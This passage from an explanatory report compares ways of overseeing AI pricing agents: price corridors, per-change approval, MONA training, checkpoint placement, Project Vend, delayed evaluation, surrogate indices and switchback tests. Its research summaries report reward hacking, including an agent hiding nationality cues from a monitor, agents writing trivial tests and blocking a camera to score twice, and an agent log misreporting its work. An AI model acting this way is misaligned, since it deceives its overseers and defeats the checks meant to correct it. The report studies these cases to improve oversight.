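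The firm could limit the tests to a tenth of its customers. If customers' purchases vary independently, this cuts the stuck seller's loss from testing from $10 a period to $1 but lengthens the test from 16 periods to 160, so the total cost is still $160. A firm that can survive a few poor weeks is usually better off with a short test on many customers, because it ends the larger loss from the wrong price sooner.

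If a test supports a new price, the firm can move the corridor to it. The corridor shouldn't follow the agent's latest price automatically, because the agent could then drift as before. A wider corridor won't solve every case. For the pattern shop to find its better peak, a corridor around $20 would have to reach at least $54, which is far too wide to stop drift, so the firm would have to schedule a trial of higher prices itself.

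## Does approval of every change keep an agent on course?

A price corridor limits an agent without anyone reviewing its individual decisions. A firm can instead use per-iteration approval, which requires an overseer to approve each change before it takes effect. Every Monday, the pattern shop's agent would ask the shop's owner to approve a change, such as a rise from $20.00 to $20.40, and the old price would stay until the owner agreed.

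Requiring the owner to approve every change stops mistakes that anyone can recognise, such as a misplaced decimal point that turns $20 into $200. It is less likely to stop drift or a stable but poor price, because the owner has to decide before the slow results arrive.

Researchers also use "approval" for a training method in which an overseer scores each step and the agent learns to take steps that score well. After training, the agent may act without asking anyone. A firm could use either kind of approval without the other, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

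### Training an agent on approval

In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents, which take the action they expect their overseer to rate most highly, rather than the one they expect to lead to the best outcome. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), and tested it.

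MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. It targets hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages these because it adjusts each action to raise the total reward from that step to the end. MONA adjusts each action to raise only

immediate reward + approval,

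where approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. What actually happens later does not change the score. The agent therefore gains nothing from a trick that pays off three steps later, unless the overseer already likes the first step.

Suppose the pattern shop's agent also writes the emails to subscribers, and ordinary training rewards it for renewals. It might learn to make the cancellation link harder to find, a little at a time. Under MONA, the owner would score each email when the agent wrote it, and the extra renewals would not count towards its reward.

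Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on invented loan applications. A language model first summarised each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that income and expenses indicated the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

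With ordinary training, the agent scored more than 0.4. It had learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitoring model penalised it by less than 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, the agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the switch changed its score little.

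In another experiment, a model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A grader scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training wrote the same easy test ten times. For a problem about sorting lists, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent had a lower measured score, but its programs did better on tests the researchers had held back. Both agents received the same reward for each step, but only ordinary training also credited the tests with the reward that the program later received.

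### Why later results stay out, and what that costs

Basing approval on what an action actually leads to can bring back the behaviour that approval was meant to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues gave each loan summary to a separate model that did not change during training, and used the reward from that model's decision as the approval. The agent learned to sway the separate model through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected decisions again. In the extreme case, an overseer who waits for the final result and scores every step by it is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

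The drawback is that the agent won't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't expect it to work. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the second Go game between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An agent trained on their approval would probably never have learned it.

The loss depends on the quality of the forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if approval correctly measures the reward an expert would go on to get after each action, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. If it measures the reward the best possible policy would get, the agent is optimal. They say that current systems probably don't need MONA, and that developers should first try to monitor agents more closely.

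MONA removes the agent's reason to plan around its overseer, but the agent still learns the overseer's mistakes. For a seller with slow feedback, the weak point is the overseer's forecasts. Suppose the pattern shop's owner wrongly believes that customers who pay more than $25 renew as often as everyone else. The owner approves price rises past $25, the agent learns to make them, and the missing renewals six months later never lower the score of those rises.

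Writing good forecasts for every training step also takes a lot of work, so a firm may want a model to supply them. Heath (2026) tried this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using a small game from the original paper. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when a box goes in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice.

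| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with approval from a trained model, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and exact approval come from data the original team released. Heath's own runs were far shorter, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million, and he ran most settings only once. An agent that has barely learned to push a box has little opportunity to cheat, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. With more training, the agent might learn the task properly or start to cheat.

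### When should a person check?

The most obvious drawback of having a person approve live decisions is the time it takes them. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a model that places checks to minimise that time. They first watched eight people use commercial agents for tasks such as booking a hotel and filling in a spreadsheet. Most looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went through the agent's steps from the beginning, corrected the first mistake and waited while the agent redid the rest.

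The model adds up the expected time for all of this and compares every possible set of checkpoints. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, and the user always checks at the end but could also check after step 5. In the paper's simulation of image editing, a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a past step takes 3 seconds and redoing a step takes 10 seconds.

| First mistake | Check only at the end | Extra check after step 5 | Time saved |
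|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | Inspect 2 steps, redo 9 | Inspect 2 steps, redo 4 | 40 seconds |
| Step 9 | Inspect 9 steps, redo 2 | Inspect 4 steps, redo 2 | 5 seconds |
| None | Nothing to fix | Nothing to fix | −10 seconds |

The last column subtracts the 10 seconds for the extra check. The model weights such outcomes by their probabilities, so an unreliable agent gets more checks. In a simulated 16-step task, the model placed a check after nearly every step when the agent got 70% or fewer of its steps right, and only one, at the end, when the agent got 99% right.

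Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the model's checkpoints and a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them. They reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late.

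The experiment did not test approving every step, so it shows only that a few well-placed checks can work better than one check at the end. In the earlier study, one participant said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

These tasks took about four minutes, and anyone who looked carefully could see that the agent had chosen the wrong item. In the model, too, a check always reveals whether the work so far is correct. Poor prices are more like a hotel in the earlier study, which cost slightly more than the alternatives but had better transport links. The agent's choice wasn't clearly wrong, and two participants didn't identify it as a problem. At the pattern shop, even a careful owner can't tell in week 12 whether customers will renew in week 38, and a check that can't reveal the mistake takes time without saving any.

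The model relies on an estimate of how often the agent is right, so it could also lead a firm to check less when it should check more. The seller stuck at $8 predicts its sales correctly every week. A firm that judged it by those forecasts would rate it as almost perfectly reliable and cut the checks to a minimum.

### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

In a later phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), one language model had to approve another's financial decisions in running a real business, a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, a version of Claude ran the shop without such a manager for about a month and lost money. It quoted prices for metal cubes without finding out what they cost, and sold them at a loss. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. When an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for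 its 25% staff discount, it announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the shopkeeper better tools and added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Under the chief executive's rules, every financial decision needed its approval. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive turned down more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many.

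A shop loses the whole price when it gives a full refund, so replacing discounts with refunds could easily leave it worse off. Suppose a shop selling $10 items used to give 100 discounts of $1 and ten full refunds a month, which cost it $200 in revenue. With 80% fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, it would lose $20 + $300 = $320, but a manager that tracked only discounts would report a large improvement.

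Anthropic attributes the manager's poor judgement to both agents running on the same underlying model, so that the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots. For example, both agents were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be bought in January. An employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Required procedures helped more than the manager did. Anthropic instructed the shopkeeper to look up prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. The inventory system also began to show what the shop had paid for each item. These changes gave the shopkeeper facts it had ignored, whereas the manager mostly gave a second opinion from the same point of view.

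The shop's results improved over the second phase, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic suggests this may have happened despite the manager. Nobody can measure the manager's effect, because the models, tools and instructions all changed, and customers had begun to tire of asking for deals.

### What the approver sees

A human approver would not share a language model's blind spots, but may have the same data. If the seller stuck at $8 asked its owner to approve the 16-period test at $7 and $9, the seller would forecast a loss, and its records would give the owner no reason to disagree. An owner who refuses every change with a forecast loss would block the experiment that could move the agent away from $8.

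An agent's description of its own work can also mislead an approver. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a technology firm use an agent that operates a web browser. In one task, the agent's log recorded three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the browser showed that the agent had added only two. In a harder task, comparing the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In a later study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

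Even an approver with accurate information can allow drift by comparing each price only with the last one. The pattern shop's requests would look like this if the agent raised its price by 2% a week:

| Week | Request | Change from last week | Change from launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 to $20.40 | 2% | 2% |
| 6 | $22.08 to $22.52 | 2% | 13% |
| 12 | $24.87 to $25.36 | 2% | 27% |
| 26 | $32.81 to $33.47 | 2% | 67% |

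An owner who thinks a 2% rise is harmless would approve all 26 requests. Adding last week's revenue to each request would not help, because first payments rise with the price. Including revenue could even lead to a worse result in a market like the one where each of the shop's price cuts looked like a gain.

Approvers also run out of time and attention. The manager in Project Vend ruled on at least 900 requests for lenient treatment in a business with a handful of vending machines. A retailer that changes 500 prices a day and spends 30 seconds reviewing each one would need more than four hours of review a day. The coding agent AutoKernel tries a new edit about every 90 seconds, so at 30 seconds each, an approver would spend a third of an overnight run reviewing edits. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes large software organisations where reviewers were already scarce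 before agents began to propose changes.

Eight of the 12 employees in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study said they would like to leave an agent running, do something else and come back later. But many found its records long and repetitive, which made it hard to catch up.

An approver who usually says no can still let a bad change through if the agent keeps asking. Suppose the approver mistakenly accepts a harmful change 10% of the time, and the agent submits a new version after each refusal. If the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of seven versions gets through is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. An approver who sees the earlier refusals next to the new request is less likely to let one through.

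### Can better requests fix this?

The simplest improvement is to show the change since launch in every request, next to the limit the owner recorded before launch. The owner still has to judge whether the change is good. In week 7, the request would show that the price is up 15% and first payments are up 11%, and the owner might reasonably agree to continue.

A clearer display may also make approvers more confident without making them more accurate. In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who used the old display. These estimates are rough because the study was so small, but they are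 a reason to use fixed limits as well as good summaries.

Each request could also include a prediction that the owner can check later. For the rise to $25.36, the agent might predict 149 sign-ups that week and a 60% renewal rate in week 38. The owner would record both before approving the change, because without a record the agent could make up an explanation for any result afterwards. If only 30% renew, the owner knows which belief was wrong and when the agent acted on it.

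The prediction has to be about something uncertain. The seller at $8 would build up a perfect record from its weekly forecasts, but a test at $7 would prove its prediction for that price wrong. An owner who wants to learn from predictions therefore has to approve some tests of prices the agent doesn't favour.

Slow results also mean that the owner at first has no track record by which to judge the agent's predictions. The pattern shop's owner could therefore allow only five unresolved predictions at a time. At 2% a change, the price could rise by about 10% before the first renewals came in, instead of 67%. The limit would also slow an agent that was moving towards a better price.

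If the firm also trains its agent on approval, even accurate predictions can reinforce cheating. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who asks a prediction market how well each loan summary will turn out. Traders might spot the hidden hints about nationality and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed, and the agent would learn to cheat again. A forecast is safe to use as a training reward only if the overseer understands the reason for it.

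### Who should approve, and which changes?

An independent approver catches more mistakes than one with the same weaknesses as the agent. Suppose an agent proposes ten harmful changes, and an approver normally misses a fifth of harmful proposals. If the approver's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, it approves two of the ten on average. If it shares the blind spot behind eight of them, it approves all eight and a fifth of the other two, or 8.4 on average.

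Wang and colleagues used a language model to judge which kinds of control could have caught each error in the 95 failed agent runs described earlier. Independent judges who read the evidence that the agents had ignored, and checks of the agents' beliefs against the outside world, were among the controls that covered most cases. Nobody has tested whether such judges would have prevented the failures.

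To be useful, an approver also needs data that doesn't come from the agent, such as results from a holdout, suppliers' invoices or conversations with customers who left. To check a particular change, the approver should look at the shop's actual prices and orders, not only at the agent's account of them.

The firm can keep the work manageable by requiring approval only for large or irreversible changes. Even in the second phase of Project Vend, the shopkeeper had to ask a person to make each purchase. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. A refusal also has to stop the change. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, after which the agent can still go ahead, from a gate that controls whether the change happens.

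A size threshold for single changes would exempt the pattern shop's agent, since it never changes the price by more than 2% at a time. The firm should instead measure the distance from the last price that a person approved. With a threshold of 10%, the agent would need approval in weeks 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, so the owner would have five reviews instead of 26 and more time for each. But every approval would reset the 10% allowance, so each request should still show the total change since launch.

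Deciding which price changes are irreversible is harder. Software can restore an old price in seconds, but it can't make customers forget the new one. In Anderson and Simester's catalogue experiment, a single mailing with deep discounts reduced orders from some of the firm's customers over the next 28 months. An owner could therefore let the agent make small changes alone but require personal approval for deep discounts. Jarmak recommends extending an agent's authority separately for each type of action, because success with one type is not evidence about another. An owner following this advice would not let the agent run a half-price sale just because its 2% changes had been harmless for a year.

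## Is it better to judge the agent later, on settled results?

An overseer who approves a price in advance has to guess how it will turn out. Under delayed evaluation, the firm lets a change take effect but decides whether to keep it only after its results have settled. The procedure has four steps:

1. The firm freezes one version of the agent, including its instructions, notes and estimate of demand.
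2. The frozen version sets prices for part of the market, while a holdout stays on the old policy.
3. The firm waits until the results of those prices have arrived and stopped changing.
4. If the new version did better, the firm keeps it. Otherwise it rolls the agent back, which means restoring the old version along with its old notes and estimates.

A frozen version may still change prices, such as by charging more in December, as long as it follows the same rule throughout. The agent can work on its next version during the trial, but no customer sees it. If the agent changed partway through, the trial would measure only the combined effect of its versions.

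Many trials will end without a clear winner, and the firm should then go back to the old version. If it kept every version that wasn't clearly worse, it could lose 1% at a time without ever failing a test. This rule will also reject some small improvements.

With delayed evaluation, the shop whose customers got used to low prices would have rejected every price cut, because each one lowered settled revenue. After the first cut, from $5 to $3.75, weekly revenue drops below its old level in the sixth week and settles $16 lower. The shop has to compare weekly revenue after it settles, because until week 14, total revenue since the first cut stays above what the old price would have earned.

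A 20-week trial of that first cut across the whole shop would cost about $390. About $310 of that is lost after the rollback, while customers still expect to pay $3.75. Without the trial, the shop ends up losing $28 a week for as long as it keeps its final price.

The procedure would not have helped the seller stuck at $8, whose agent never proposes another price to evaluate.

### A test on medical notes

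*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) compared choosing a version after the run with steering the agent during it. The system, Pythia, checks whether doctors' notes mention a particular symptom. After each iteration, language-model agents explain the errors and rewrite the system's instructions. The researchers started Pythia with only the symptom's name, ran seven iterations on 200 notes, and tested each version on another 200.

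Shortness of breath appeared in 23% of the notes, chest pain in 12% and brain fog, a common complaint in long COVID, in 3%. The system's sensitivity for brain fog (the share of true cases it found) swung between 1 and 0. The system repeatedly tightened its instructions to avoid false alarms, then loosened them after missing real cases. In two of the seven iterations it found no cases at all, yet its accuracy was 95–97% because only about six of the 200 test notes mentioned brain fog.

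Pythia already had a limited form of rollback. When a version scored lower than the one before, the system returned to the earlier version and tried to improve that. This did not stop the swings, so Cagan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a steering agent that told the system to try another direction whenever the score failed to improve. The second was a selector that picked the version with the highest score on the first 200 notes after all seven iterations had finished.

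The table gives each method's F1 score on the other 200 notes. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method finds most cases and raises few false alarms.

| Symptom | Last iteration | With steering | Selected version | Experts' word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Chest pain | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Shortness of breath | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

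Steering did the most damage on the rarest symptom, brain fog, where the steered system scored 0.47 on the notes it learned from and zero on new ones. The selector avoided this failure. It beat the experts' word lists by 331% on brain fog and 7% on chest pain, but scored 5% below them on shortness of breath. The brain fog gain is less impressive than it looks because the word list for that symptom flagged every note.

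The selector also chose the first iteration for all three symptoms, so the system would have done as well by stopping there. The second iteration would have scored 0.44 on brain fog, but the selector passed it over because it had only a handful of cases, too few to rank the versions reliably.

*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the Massachusetts General Hospital researchers' own summary, draws a general lesson from this about unstable processes: "Let it run, then pick the best outcome." That is much harder in a slow market. Pythia's notes were already on file, so every version could classify the same 200 notes immediately, and no patient's care depended on the bad versions. The pattern shop would have to try its versions on paying customers. Testing seven versions for six months each would take three and a half years, and the last would be tested in a different market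 from the first. Running all seven simultaneously would divide the shop's visitors among them.

### Predicting the settled result

A firm can shorten the wait by forecasting the slow result from early measurements. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to combine several of them. The firm fits a formula that predicts the slow result from the early measurements, using old records where that result is already known. It then applies the formula to the customers in a trial and compares the average forecasts for the old and new versions.

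Suppose the pattern shop's past subscribers had a 10% chance of renewing, plus 8 percentage points for each pattern they opened in the first month and 20 points if they left automatic payment on. At a new price, customers open three patterns on average instead of four, and 50% leave automatic payment on instead of 60%. The index predicts that the renewal rate will fall by 10 points, 8 from the drop in patterns opened and 2 from the drop in automatic payment. The shop has this forecast after one month instead of six.

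The 2025 version of *The Surrogate Index* tests the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California. Over nine years, the programme raised participants' average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The gain over the first six quarters was 11.7 points, so assuming it would last would have given an estimate almost twice as large as the actual effect. An index built from records in three other parts of California used the same six quarters and predicted 6.1 points. With only one quarter of data, it predicted 1.1. The method also needed nine years of records from the other areas, which a new business wouldn't have.

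The key assumption is that the change affects the slow result only through the early measurements. Two subscribers with the same measurements must be equally likely to renew, whichever price they pay. A price change can easily break this assumption, because a customer who joined at $33 may use the patterns as much as one who joined at $20 and still refuse to pay $33 again. The old formula must also hold for the customers in the trial, which is doubtful if every past subscriber paid $20.

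Old records can mislead even when the early measurements capture the whole effect. People who are keen on sewing open more patterns and also renew more often, so the records exaggerate how much opening one more pattern increases renewals. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that when a hidden factor like this affects both measures, short-term engagement can rise while long-term retention falls.

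The index becomes less reliable if the agent optimises it. The shop's agent could send every subscriber a free pattern in the first month. If they all opened it, the forecast would rise by 8 points, even if nobody became more likely to renew. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises clicks on an advertisement without raising purchases. A participant in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues called this "metric gaming". If engagement after seven days has predicted engagement after 60, a team can make that prediction unreliable by sending a notification every seven days.

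Adding measurements makes the index harder to game. In the clickbait example, time spent on the website would help show that the visitors had no interest in the product. It is safer still to leave the index out of the agent's objective, use it only to screen versions, and check it against settled results. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that even a few long experiments are valuable for this check.

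In the experiments behind *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, the Boston Globe used the method to choose discounts, predicting subscribers' long-run revenue from six months of payments and reading. The researchers estimate that these discounts brought in $4–5 million more over three years than the old policy would have. Discounts chosen using the true later revenue did not do detectably better, although Sigerson and colleagues note that the comparison had little power to detect a difference. The newspaper also kept some randomness in its offers so that the researchers could update the policy for later subscribers.

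### Switching the whole market back and forth

A holdout is misleading if one group's prices affect the other group. A switchback experiment avoids this by repeatedly switching the whole market between the old and new versions. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company testing a new way to set fares. If only some drivers got the new fares, their behaviour would affect the other drivers' income. The company can instead choose one version at random for the whole city every hour or two, over a couple of weeks.

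The method works badly when one version's effects carry over into the next period. The effect of surge pricing on a ride-hailing platform typically fades within an hour or two, but customers' price expectations take much longer to adjust. Suppose the shop with the reference price alternated weekly between $5 and $3.75. Its customers would come to expect about $4.40, so $5 would seem expensive and $3.75 cheap. The shop would take $215 a week at $5 and $260 a week at $3.75. The cut would appear to gain $45 a week, although a permanent cut loses $16.

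Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, recommend ignoring the data from a "burn-in" period after each switch. They found that, when effects carry over, a standard switchback experiment must run eight times as long to halve its error, but only slightly more than four times as long with a suitable burn-in.

If the shop held each price for 26 weeks and ignored the first 13, it would estimate a loss of about $13 a week, close to the true figure. But the year would then provide only one comparison, and a new competitor in July could distort it. As *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out, a switchback can produce many observations but few independent assignments. A switchback therefore saves time only when effects fade quickly.

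Customers can also learn that a discount recurs regularly and wait for it. Wu, Johari and colleagues (2024), in *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand*, calculated how much this distorts a test. Suppose a price cut would really bring ten extra sales per dollar, and the seller offers a small discount in a randomly chosen quarter of all periods. If customers value a purchase next period at 80% of one today, some of them put off buying at full price. Sales in discounted and full-price periods then differ by 20 per dollar instead of ten. The seller overestimates how sensitive customers are to price and may cut a price it should raise.

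A longer test with the same two prices doesn't help, because the seller still can't tell patient customers from price-sensitive ones. Wu and colleagues correct for this by adding a third price, twice as far below the full price as the first discount. If each discount appears in a quarter of the periods, the measured difference is 20 sales per dollar between the two discounted prices and 30 between the smaller discount and the full price. Doubling the 20 and subtracting the 30 gives 10, the true figure. The correction is exact only for very small discounts. It also makes the estimate noisier, so in a short test the uncorrected figure can be closer to the truth. Finally, it assumes that customers don't get used to the lower prices.

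### What the wait costs

The pattern shop needs time to sign up customers for a trial and then to wait for their results. If it signs them up over 13 weeks, the last of them reach their renewal date 26 weeks later, so each trial takes 39 weeks. At that rate, the shop can evaluate four versions in three years, compared with 156 weekly changes. It can evaluate more if it starts a new trial every 13 weeks, but then it has to design each new version before the renewals from the previous two trials have come in.

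While it waits for renewals, the shop must still choose a price for new customers. Going back to the old price limits the damage if the new one is bad, but delays the gain if it is good. For the shop that charges $20 but should charge $50, that gain is $1,800 a week.

Faster, less reliable tests may therefore be better in some businesses. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, in which decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) argues that running more tests outweighs the lost reliability. A rough calculation supports this. Two-week tests allow 26 decisions a year, and two-month tests allow six. If 5% of the quick decisions are wrong and all the slow ones are right, quick testing is better unless a wrong decision loses more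 than about 14 times what a right one gains.

That argument is weaker for a pricing agent, because a price change is more likely to have opposite early and late effects. An agent that searches for changes with good early figures will also tend to find changes for which those figures are misleading.

Rollback can't undo every effect of a change. It doesn't bring back customers who have left or make shoppers forget a half-price sale, and Zillow still had to sell thousands of homes after it stopped buying. When the effects can't be undone, a late evaluation can only prevent further mistakes.

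### Why the best version looks better than it is

A firm that tries many versions and keeps the one with the best results will usually overestimate how good that version is, because its results are partly due to luck. Suppose a trial measures each version's revenue with a standard error of 4%. If all the versions are equally good, the winner will still appear to beat a typical version by an average of about 4% when there are four versions and about 7% when there are 16.

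If the versions really differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. With a standard deviation of 2% between their true revenues, the genuine share is

2² / (2² + 4²) = 20%.

| Versions tried | Winner's apparent lead, all equally good | Winner's apparent lead, true differences of 2% | Genuine part of that lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 4.6% | 0.9% |
| 7 | 5.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
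| 16 | 7.1% | 7.9% | 1.6% |

Choosing the winner still makes sense, because on average it is better than the others. But a firm that pays 3% of revenue to switch to a version that appears to be 6% better will lose money.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test. After many rewrites, the models scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on a 16-question test than on 600 other questions. With a 256-question test, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Most rewrites after the first made the model worse.

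Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not produce better models over whole runs. Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 questions not used for selection removed the average bias from the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

Correcting the overestimate isn't always worthwhile. In simulations, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, found that a firm should use the uncorrected averages if it only wants to pick the best option. A correction helps if the firm wants to forecast the winner's revenue and the options are similar. But corrections add noise, which can make it harder to tell whether the winner beats the current policy.

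In a slow market, testing the winner again on new customers means another full wait. The pattern shop can avoid that wait by randomly splitting the customers in each trial, then using one half to pick the winner and the other to estimate the winner's gain. This gives a fairer estimate, but the shop chooses less accurately because halving the customers raises the standard error from 4% to 5.7%.

### Matching the rule to the change

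A firm that approves a change in advance can't yet see its slow results, but waiting to evaluate the change until those results settle allows some of the harm to happen first. The firm can combine approval with delayed evaluation by approving a small trial, waiting for its results to settle and only then deciding whether to extend the change to everyone.

The best choice depends on how long the results take and how easily the firm can undo the change. None of these experiments compared approval with delayed evaluation in a slow market, so the recommendations below are inferred from the drawbacks of each method.

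| Time until results settle | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Hours or days | Late evaluation alone, as for an edit to computer code | Approval first, then late evaluation to guide the next decision, as for an email to every customer |
| Weeks or months | Late evaluation on part of the market, with approval once the total change passes a set limit, as for the price to new subscribers | Approval of a small trial, late evaluation, then a second approval before expanding, as for a half-price sale |
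| Longer than the market stays the same | Approval based on early measurements, with late results used to check the forecasts | Approval of every large commitment, with a cap on the total at risk, as for buying homes |
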